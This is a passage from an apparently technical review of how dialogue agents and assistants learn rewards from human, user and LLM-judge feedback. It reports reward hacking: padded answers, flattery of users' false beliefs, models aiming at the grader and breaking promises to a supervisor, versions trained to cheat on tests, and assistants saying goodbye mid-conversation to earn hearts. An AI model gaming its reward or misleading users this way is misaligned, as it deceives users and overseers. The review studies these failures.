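Random errors of this kind cannot make the agent worse, but a pattern the reward model has learned can, if it stops holding outside the labelled data. Suppose that longer answers were usually better in the labelled pairs because they contained more information. The agent can then raise its score by padding its answers, even when the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues report very long answers of this kind in other experiments. Pan and colleagues add that small changes of wording can alter a reward model's score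 substantially, so an agent may need to change its answers only slightly to find an error.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This large model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons. They then trained a language model to score well on the smaller reward models and used the large one to check whether its replies had improved.

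They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

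The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the penalty). For best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

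With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times in training did not. These were GPT-3 models, so the threshold may be different for newer ones.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train an assistant directly on preference pairs. With GPT-4 as judge, the share of comparisons the assistant won rose and fell according to the same formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

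### Flattery

In these experiments, the labels were correct by definition. When people supply the labels, a reward model can predict them well and still train the agent to behave undesirably, because the labels themselves reward that behaviour. Shapira and colleagues studied one example, the tendency of assistants to agree with a user's false belief.

Researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer, or had the user challenge a correct answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user had challenged a correct answer.

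When optimisation is weak, the effect on the assistant's behaviour is approximately

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is how often the starting model agrees with the false belief, $\Delta$ is the average score of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones, and $\beta$ is again the strength of optimisation. If the assistant agrees 20% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1, agreement rises by about 8 percentage points. If the assistant almost never agrees to begin with, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and little changes.

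Best-of-$n$ sampling changed the assistant's behaviour in the predicted direction. Choosing from more replies made the assistant agree more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and correct the user more often on the other prompts. An average over all prompts could therefore hide the harm to users whose mistakes fall in the first group.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for labels that favour agreement. Labellers may prefer replies that sound supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as Anthropic's crowd workers did in 2022. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

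### Agents that aim at the grader

An agent can exploit a reward model's errors without representing the reward model, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to act on their beliefs about the grader, or whatever scores their output. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who value honesty, and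 the other reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The effect of the grader's supposed preferences therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the grader's supposed preferences shifted the behaviour of the cheating versions by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

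These tests did not use a reward model for conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about chat assistants. But they suggest a serious problem for evaluating such assistants. Whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, an assistant that optimises for a high score behaves identically to one that optimises for helping the user, so evaluators cannot use good scores in those cases to distinguish the two.

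### What do the remedies achieve?

The KL penalty is the standard precaution, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, while the reward model's score was higher with it. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. The developer must also still decide how far the agent should move, and the right distance depends on how good the reward model is.

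Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate that distance to the number of labels. In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks harm. Because of the logarithm, a hundred times as many labels, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises this limit only from about 6.9 to 11.5.

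They tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The square root of the logarithm of $M$ fitted the best true score well for reward models of three sizes. For the smallest, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root did not. The formula still needs testing with reinforcement learning, because they only selected or reweighted existing replies.

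Taken literally, the formula implies that 500 times as many labels would produce about 40% more improvement. At \$1.30 each, the human labels would cost \$390,000 instead of \$780.

In the 2022 experiments, over-optimisation also did steadily less damage as the reward model grew. Another approach is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of such ensembles, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. According to the title of the second, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble is unlikely to remove a bias that all its members learned from the same labels, such as a preference for flattery.

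Developers can penalise a known bias directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing flattery. If every agreeing reply to a prompt scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5. They did not train an assistant with it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced flattery under best-of-$n$ sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The method needs a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and the agent may learn to exploit that program's errors too. Correcting one bias also does not necessarily stop over-optimisation. In the 2024 study of direct training on preference pairs, a correction for length did not stop performance from falling and may have made the problem worse.

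Fresh labels deal with the change in the agent's conversations more directly. The developer trains the agent for a while, collects labels on its new replies, fits a new reward model and continues. A Cambridge restaurant system went further and learned its policy and reward model together during calls with users. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final true score by

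$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$$

They did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. The predicted gain is $1.39\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$ for four rounds and $2.64\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$ for 14, the number of stages in which Meta collected data for Llama 2. If each round needs a full set of labels, 14 rounds cost three and a half times as much as four but bring less than twice the gain.

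## Can the same reward be learned from fewer human labels?

Fresh labels keep a reward model up to date with a changing agent, but many add little. If a caller asks for a cheap restaurant, hears a name and phone number within three turns and says thank you, a reward model trained on similar calls can probably predict the rating. One way to save labels is to reuse one estimator across domains, as Ultes and colleagues did with bus calls. Researchers have also tried asking users only about calls whose ratings are uncertain, learning from recordings of people who do the job well, annotating only some of those recordings, and using users' unprompted reactions.

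### Asking only about doubtful calls

Active learning means requesting a label only where the model is unsure. The restaurant system that Su and colleagues built in 2016 does this during live telephone calls, and it learns its reward model and its policy together. After each call, it goes through four steps:

1. Compress the dialogue. The system describes each turn by 74 numbers, a condensed version of the 617 that the 2015 classifier used. A recurrent network reads the turns forwards and backwards and averages its summaries into 64 numbers for the whole call. During training, a second network has to reconstruct the turns from those 64 numbers, so this step needs no labels.
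2. Predict success. A Gaussian-process classifier compares the 64 numbers with those of calls that users have already rated.
3. Ask the user whether the call succeeded, but only if the prediction is uncertain.
4. Update. If the user answers, the answer decides the reward and the call joins the rated ones. Otherwise the prediction decides the reward. Either way, the policy learns from the usual reward for success and length.

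The classifier assumes that similar calls have similar outcomes. It measures the similarity of two calls $d$ and $d'$ by

$$k(d, d') = p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d - d' \rVert^2}{2l^2}\right) + \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is largest when the two sets of 64 numbers are identical, and $l$ controls how quickly it shrinks as they move apart. The second is the noise term, which by convention applies only when both arguments are the same call. It represents the part of a rating that doesn't help predict the ratings of similar calls, such as a careless answer. When the noise term is large, one rating that contradicts ten others hardly changes the prediction. The system estimates $p$, $l$ and $\sigma_n$ from the rated calls.

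For a new call, the classifier produces a score with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and converts them into a probability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system asks the user if this probability lies between $1 - \lambda$ and $\lambda$. The threshold $\lambda$ starts at 1, so the first callers always get the question. It falls to 0.85 over the first 50 calls and stays there. Suppose a call has a mean score of 1.5. If many similar calls have ratings and the variance is 0.5, the probability is 0.89 and the system does not ask. If the call is unusual and the variance is 3, the probability is 0.77 and it does.

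Su and colleagues trained three policies this way, each on 850 calls from people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The system requested 454 ratings in total, about 150 per policy. A comparison system learned from every caller's rating. The table shows how many callers reported success, with one standard error.

| Training calls | Learning from every rating | Asking only when unsure |
|---|---|---|
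| 400 to 500 | 90.7% ± 1.7 | 91.7% ± 1.6 |
| 500 to 850 | 87.1% ± 1.0 | 90.9% ± 0.9 |

The first difference is within error. The second is statistically significant, and Su and colleagues attribute it to the noise term, which protects the policy from careless ratings. But the standard errors are about what 1,050 independent calls would give, so they seem to leave out variation among the three policies in each group. One policy that did poorly by chance could explain part of the gap. A third system didn't ask users for ratings, because its success classifier had learned from 1,000 simulated dialogues. It reached 89.0% between calls 400 and 500, also within error of the others, but it required a user simulator.

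The experimenters also had callers' ratings for the 2,096 calls where the system did not request one. Callers reported 204 of these calls as failures, but the classifier identified only 52% of them, so about 98 failed calls earned the 20 points for success. The classifier almost never labelled a successful call as a failure. Su and colleagues explain that failures became rare as the policy improved, so the classifier had few examples of them to learn from.

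Requesting ratings only when the classifier is uncertain does not correct its confident mistakes. If the policy began to fail in a way that the classifier confidently scored as success, the system would keep rewarding those failures without requesting a rating. Also requesting ratings for a small random sample of the dialogues the classifier is confident about would guard against this with few extra labels.

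The compression network also needed data. It was trained on 8,565 earlier calls to the same restaurant service, which needed no labels but which a new service would not have. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation*, instead trained the network on 1,000 simulated dialogues with success labels. The agent learned slightly faster at first than with the original network, but after 300 calls the two versions performed about equally well. They also found that the 74 numbers, which record how sure the agent is of each detail but not the specific area or food, predict success almost as well as the full 617. A classifier that uses only these 74 should be easier to move to another domain.

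### Learning from people who do the job well

If skilled operators have already handled many calls, a developer may be able to use recordings of those calls instead of ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from what the operators did, so the developer has to trust that they chose well.

Good recordings are difficult to collect. El Asri and colleagues (2016) explain that inverse methods need many expert demonstrations, and that some also need random behaviour to learn how users respond, which people find hard to produce on purpose. Other methods must retrain a full policy for each candidate reward. Researchers have also had a hidden person choose the replies after seeing the speech recogniser's output, but Su and colleagues see no reason to think that such a person chooses optimally, especially when recognition is poor.

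The recordings also have to be good. In the tests on artificial problems described earlier, inverse methods matched regression on scores only if the recorded behaviour was optimal in a large enough share of states. The required share rose with the number of recordings, probably because extra scores make the learned reward more accurate, while extra recordings of a flawed expert repeat the same flaws. The scores were useful even with random errors of about a tenth of the scale. A company with plenty of logs from a mediocre agent would therefore do better to pay for scores than to treat the logs as demonstrations.

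Adversarial training also learns from examples of good conversation, but it trains the reward model and the agent against each other. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell human replies from the agent's, and the agent's reward is the probability that its reply is human. Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, applied the idea to whole conversations about restaurants. Their discriminator $D$ learns to maximise

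$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim \text{good}}\left[\log D(d)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \text{agent}}\left[\log\left(1 - D(d)\right)\right]$$

where the good dialogues are successful examples. With unlimited data, the best discriminator would give each dialogue $d$ the value

$$D(d) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(d)}{p_{\text{good}}(d) + p_{\text{agent}}(d)}$$

If a course of conversation makes up 2% of the good examples and 6% of the agent's dialogues, it earns a reward of 0.25, so the agent gains by producing it less often. Once the agent's dialogues match the examples, everything earns 0.5 and the agent has no reason to change, even if users would prefer other dialogues to the examples.

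Liu and Lane started with an agent that had learned by copying 1,612 recorded dialogues. They first trained the discriminator on 500 successful dialogues and 500 random ones, drawn from the recordings and from simulation. The agent then talked to a simulated user, received the discriminator's output as its reward at the end of each dialogue, and updated its policy after every 25 dialogues. The discriminator also learned from each batch of 25, using them as examples of the agent's behaviour.

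After 6,000 dialogues, the agent trained with the discriminator's reward had a success rate 7.4% higher than that of the agent that only copied. With a hand-designed reward, which gave a point for each detail the agent got right, the gain was 4.2%. An agent rewarded simply for success did best, but that reward requires knowing the user's goal. The discriminator's reward produced its gain even though the discriminator classified only 70.6% of test dialogues correctly.

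The method still needed labels, because a person or program had to pick out the successful examples. With 100 successful examples, the discriminator's rewards were useless for training, and with 250 they brought no clear improvement. The active learner needed only about 150 ratings for a similar restaurant task, though it also had the 8,565 unlabelled calls. The two systems differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

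Training was also less stable than with a fixed reward, because the discriminator kept changing. As the agent improved, it found successful dialogues that looked unlike the original examples, and the discriminator gave them low rewards. Liu and Lane addressed this by letting users report good dialogues and adding these to the examples. Positive feedback on 10% or 20% of dialogues raised the success rate, so even this method worked better with some judgements from users.

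### Annotating only some of the recordings

Learning from demonstrations can require another kind of annotation. Many agents choose among coded actions, so an annotator has to translate recorded speech into the same code. If an operator offers two restaurants by name, the annotator marks the turn as "inform, restaurant name" and records what the user has asked for so far. These annotations describe what happened without judging its quality, but they still take a lot of work.

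Huang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Dialogue Policy Learning via Stochastic Reward Estimation*, reduced this work on MultiWOZ, a collection of 8,438 conversations between people about restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. They annotated the operators' actions in only a small share of the dialogues. A network learned from that share to infer the missing actions from the operator's words and from how the user's recorded requests changed. It also placed actions with similar effects close together, so that a wrong guess would do less harm. A second network then learned to predict the operator's next action. The agent's reward for an action $a_t$ is

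$$r_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{dialogue so far})$$

An action earns −0.69 if the network gives it a probability of 0.5, and −4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The agent therefore gets feedback at every turn on whether it is moving the conversation forward as an operator would.

The table shows success rates with simulated users. GDPL is a 2019 method that also learns a reward from demonstrations, and here it used a network that filled in missing annotations.

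| Reward | 5% fully annotated | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 34.1% | 36.7% | 41.2% |
| Adversarial (Liu and Lane) | 35.6% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| GDPL with inferred annotations | 51.2% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | 72.7% | 81.8% | 86.7% |

Doubling the share of labelled dialogues from 5% to 10%, or from about 420 to 840, added 9.1 points. Doubling it again to 20% added 4.9 points. The new method with 5% already beat GDPL with 20%.

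The saving is smaller than it appears from the percentages, because the remaining dialogues in the table lack annotations of the operator's actions but still include annotations of what the user wanted. When Huang and colleagues removed those as well, success at 10% fell from 81.8% to 72.4%. They also trained the simulated user on annotated user actions, and they did not reduce the number of those annotations. The reward also measures resemblance to human operators, so the agent cannot learn from it where those operators served their users badly.

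### Reactions that users give unprompted

Users of language-model assistants constantly give evidence of how good a reply was without filling in a rating form. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) lists praise, rephrased requests, complaints with or without a correction, and questions about something the reply left out. Its title describes this feedback as "noisy as a learning signal". A rephrased request may contain little information. In one example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for prompts to generate phone wallpaper, gets a list, and repeats the request, adding only the word "best". The user was apparently dissatisfied, but the message gives no reason.

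Clear reactions are also rare and mostly negative. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the user's next message in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with assistants. About 82% of these messages expressed no opinion of the reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To get more positive examples, they counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. This gave them 186,000 replies rated from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). No person labelled the replies, but the model's mistakes in classifying the reactions carry over into the ratings.

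They trained the reward model by ordinal regression, which uses the order of the four grades without assuming equal steps between them. The network estimates the probability that the grade $y$ exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and the reward is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on RewardBench, where eight conventional reward models scored between 84.8% and 95.1%. On the hardest part of another test, where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight. With the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users produced a better model. Peng and colleagues also report that an assistant trained with this reward improved at mathematics, creative writing and following instructions.

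The main side effect concerned refusals, because users complain when an assistant declines a harmful request, and those complaints look like evidence of a bad reply. Peng and colleagues had a language model find and correct 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the labels. Without these corrections, the reward model favoured complying over refusing. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts that the assistant should refuse and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts that the assistant should answer.

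*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a signal that needs no interpretation by a language model. Users of Meta's assistant can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a classifier on a million replies to predict whether each one would get a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant that had not trained on the classifier's score, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts. The researchers then trained assistants on combined rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested them on the live service with at least a million prompts each.

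| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, but one person may send many, so the 9.7% gain (p = .034) is less certain than it looks.

The assistants became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The assistant with the largest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and answered each of a series of unclear messages with a goodbye. Users tend to give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The classifier learned this correlation correctly, but a farewell in the middle of a conversation does not make the user happier. The classifier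 also penalised valid refusals. Filtering its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Users' thanks can mislead an agent even more than hearts can. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models practise by day in a simulated shop and train each night on the attempts that a separate model judged, from the user's reaction, to have pleased the user. When simulated users reacted plainly, four of five runs improved from about 13 out of 100 to between 34 and 59 in two weeks, although none had accepted more than seven attempts for training. They mostly learned to complete the purchase.

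When the simulated users behaved more politely, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. The judging model had counted it as success when users thanked the agent for trying and left without buying anything. Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% before. Four of five runs now scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by agents trained on the true outcome. But clear verdicts were scarce, with only about two accepted attempts a day. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 for unknown reasons.

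The improved version still failed on a customer-service benchmark where the customer cannot see the company's database. In 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had not solved the customer's problem. The model correctly classified the customers' thanks as sincere, but the customers did not know that a booking was wrong or a cancellation had not gone through. Over 30 days, the larger agent's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Agents trained on the true outcome also fell, to 13%, so some of the drop had another cause. With three runs in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The customers were all simulated, and real ones may be more or less polite. Kongsilp recommends learning from a reaction only where the user could check the result.

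## Can language models replace human annotators?

Peng and colleagues used a language model only to interpret what users had written. Developers can also leave users out and have a model, called an LLM judge, decide which of two replies is better. Its labels can cost a hundredth as much as a person's, which would remove much of the expense described so far if they were as good.

### How a judge labels a pair

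The November 2026 study by Banerjee and colleagues used Qwen-3-32B, an open model, as its judge. The prompt gave the model a conversation and two replies, marked A and B, and told it to choose the more helpful and honest reply. The model wrote a reason and an answer. The study repeated this 32 times for each pair, putting the replies in random order each time, and counted the reply with more votes as preferred. It discarded ties, which made up less than 1% of pairs.

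The order of the replies matters because judges tend to favour a reply for its position. Suppose the restaurant agent could either check the food type or book at once, and the judge chooses checking 90% of the time when that reply comes first but 60% of the time when it comes second. If the order is random, checking gets about 75% of the votes and almost always wins the majority.

On average, 91.9% of the votes on helpfulness and 88.1% of the votes on summaries matched the majority. These figures measure only how consistent the judge is, since a judge that always chose the longer reply would score 100%.

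Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, kept the judge's uncertainty instead of taking a vote. They asked the model to answer "1" or "2", recorded its probability for each answer, and averaged the probabilities over both orders. The label in the example would then be 0.75. Training on that label would push the two scores only a limited distance apart, whereas a plain "better" label would keep widening the gap.

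A language model's judgments depend on its instructions. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), explicit criteria and repeated votes together raised a judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 13.5 points to 85.8%, at 1.3 times the cost. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the same kind of TikTok comments that their crowd workers had labeled. It marked 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile to immigrants when they asked one broad question, but 34% when they split the question in two, as they had for the workers. The second figure was within a point of the workers' own.

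### Labelling once or judging throughout

A developer can run the judge once, over a fixed set of pairs, and fit a reward model to the labels. Reinforcement learning then uses only the reward model. The alternative is to call the judge on every reply the agent produces during training. Lee and colleagues did this by asking for a rating from 1 to 10 and computing

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

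where $P(i \mid y, x)$ is the probability the judge gives to rating $i$ for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5, which the program rescales to lie between −1 and 1.

A general-purpose judge does not become outdated as the agent changes because, unlike a reward model, it was never fitted to the agent's early replies. The agent can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the judge was a small model, human evaluators compared summaries from a policy trained directly on the judge's scores with summaries from a policy trained on a reward model fitted to the judge's labels. They preferred those from the directly scored policy 60% of the time.

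### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues trained assistants directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, to find out whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or machine labels. They used three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

For the machine-labelled data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote conversations of one to three turns, using a random persona for the user, and two candidates for the last reply. It also wrote posts with two summaries each. Qwen-3-32B then labelled the pairs. A finished pair cost \$0.0102 for helpfulness and \$0.0194 for summaries, compared with the paper's estimate of \$1.30 for a human-labelled pair. Nearly all of the machine cost came from the 32 labelling votes. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost \$15.56 in total, while judging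 them cost \$1,052.67.

| Budget | Human-labelled pairs | Machine-labelled, helpfulness | Machine-labelled, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| \$400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| \$1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| \$13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Each assistant first learned to copy the preferred replies and then trained on the pairs. Another LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each assistant's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. The researchers trained everything twice, and both runs gave the same pattern.

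Machine labels brought most of their gains in helpfulness within a few hundred dollars, and then the gains levelled off. Olmo's win rate even fell, from a peak of 87.6% to 79.4% with \$1,000 of data, while the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human labels hardly helped at budgets up to \$1,000. At \$13,000, the best human dataset beat the best machine result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

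For summaries, the first \$100 of machine labels produced most of their gain, and human labels never performed as well. Llama's win rate peaked at 72% with machine labels, compared with 59% with \$13,000 of human labels.

The human datasets also differed in quality. HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared assistants' replies under explicit guidelines, was the best for helpfulness. SHP infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and all three models did worse after training on it than before. Anthropic's crowd-worker data ranked between the two, although the test prompts came from the same collection as that data.

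Llama won fewer summary comparisons with a mix of human and machine pairs than with either source alone. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a \$13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on machine pairs, and Llama won between 52% and 56% of comparisons with every mixture. They suggest that mixing dilutes the better source. But every mixture included at least \$130 of machine pairs, and \$100 of machine pairs alone had brought most of the gain. Adding thousands of human pairs therefore seems to have made the summaries worse.

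The two sources contain different conversations and replies as well as different labels, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. The preferred replies in the machine data came from a model that could already follow requests, so an assistant could learn much by copying them, whichever reply the judge had chosen. Having people label the machine-written pairs, or labelling them at random, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the text. The study did neither, so its results apply to whole datasets and may overstate the value of the judge's choices.

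### Human and machine labels on the same texts

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2023. They took pairs that people had already labelled, had Google's PaLM 2 label them again, and fitted one reward model to each set of labels. Human evaluators then compared the policies trained with the two reward models. The policy trained on machine labels won 50% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from a tie. Evaluators rated 88% of the machine-label policy's replies harmless in a separate test, against 76% for the human-label policy. The researchers estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

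Hakimi and colleagues also kept the texts the same, but trained classifiers instead of dialogue agents. With 3,800 labels, the classifiers were about as accurate using GPT-5.2's labels as using human ones, or slightly more accurate. The human labels cost \$316. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection for \$28, and classifiers trained on those 24,774 labels beat those trained on human labels on three of the four networks tested. People had labelled the test comments, so this result does not depend on GPT-5.2's evaluation of its own labels.

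### How often do judges agree with people?

Banerjee and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-20b, the judge that scored their assistants, with the two researchers who had labelled 50 pairs per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with the other 76%, slightly less than the 80% agreement between the researchers. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. The study did not compare Qwen-3-32B, which produced the training labels, with people.

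*FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger check, in emotional-support dialogue. It trained an agent with a judge that scored every candidate reply during reinforcement learning. The judge rated the agent's understanding of the situation, its choice of support strategy and its final response, each from 1 to 5. To reduce the effect of wording, the paper averaged the scores from three versions of the prompt.

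They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the prompts give a reply the same score and near 0 if the scores depend mostly on the prompt. It was between 0.74 and 0.79 for a single prompt and between 0.90 and 0.92 for the average of three. This is about what a standard formula predicts for averaging $k$ ratings that each have reliability $\rho$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}, \qquad \frac{3 \times 0.74}{1 + 2 \times 0.74} \approx 0.90$$

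Averaging the scores from three prompts reduces errors caused by the wording of any one prompt, but not errors that all three share. On 150 replies, the averaged scores had rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.74 with human ratings. The full reward, which also included two automatic measures, had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of overall quality.

Ren and colleagues then used a different judge to compare the new agent with an earlier system in 450 conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 74.7% of the time. But the annotators preferred the new agent in 75.3% of the conversations, so always choosing the new agent would have matched them slightly more often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.316. On a second set of 300 conversations, agreement was 71.7% and kappa was 0.441.

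The judge could therefore identify the better system overall, but it was much less reliable when judging a single conversation. Training depends on accurate judgments of single conversations, because it rewards some replies over others in the same conversation.

These checks all concern single replies, so none tests whether a judge can predict how a caller would rate a whole call. A judge that reads the transcript also has no more access to the caller's goal than an outside expert does.

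### Biases, ceilings and circular tests

Collecting more cheap AI labels can reduce random error but not remove bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers a reply and the probability that a person does. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the agent to check the food type rather than make the booking, but the AI judge prefers the check only 45% of the time. A reward model fitted to unlimited human labels would score the check $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ above the booking. One fitted to the judge's individual votes would score it 0.20 below, and more votes would only make this wrong order more certain.

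Using a second model may not expose the bias. In the study by Hakimi and colleagues, both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 39% with machine labels. A system that asks people only about doubtful cases, like the Cambridge restaurant system, would catch fewer of these errors.

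Human labels have biases too, including the preference for flattery, but a small number of them can correct a language model's labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), people relabel the pairs that a language model has probably mislabelled. On Anthropic's data, an assistant trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of comparisons. Adding human labels for randomly chosen pairs raised this to 52.5%, and using only human labels raised it to 55.7%. RLTHF beat all three with people labelling about 6% of the data. It may have worked where Banerjee and colleagues' approach failed because it corrected labels within one set of replies, whereas they combined two different sets.

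Another objection is that an agent cannot learn distinctions that its judge does not make. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the plateau in their results to the quality of the machine data, all of which came from one small generator and one judge. Training on a poor judge's scores can even make a model worse. In an early experiment in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a model made more false claims after it was trained on a weak judge's scores for its factual corrections.

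A judge does not have to write better than the agent to improve it. When Lee and colleagues replaced their large judge with one the size of the agent, evaluators still preferred the trained agent's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge. In dialogue, a model trained on its own ratings beat the starting model 66% of the time. Recognising the better of two replies is apparently easier than writing it. The judge's quality still limits how good the agent can become, but a developer can raise that limit by relabelling with a better judge, which might cost about \$1,000 for 100,000 short conversations.

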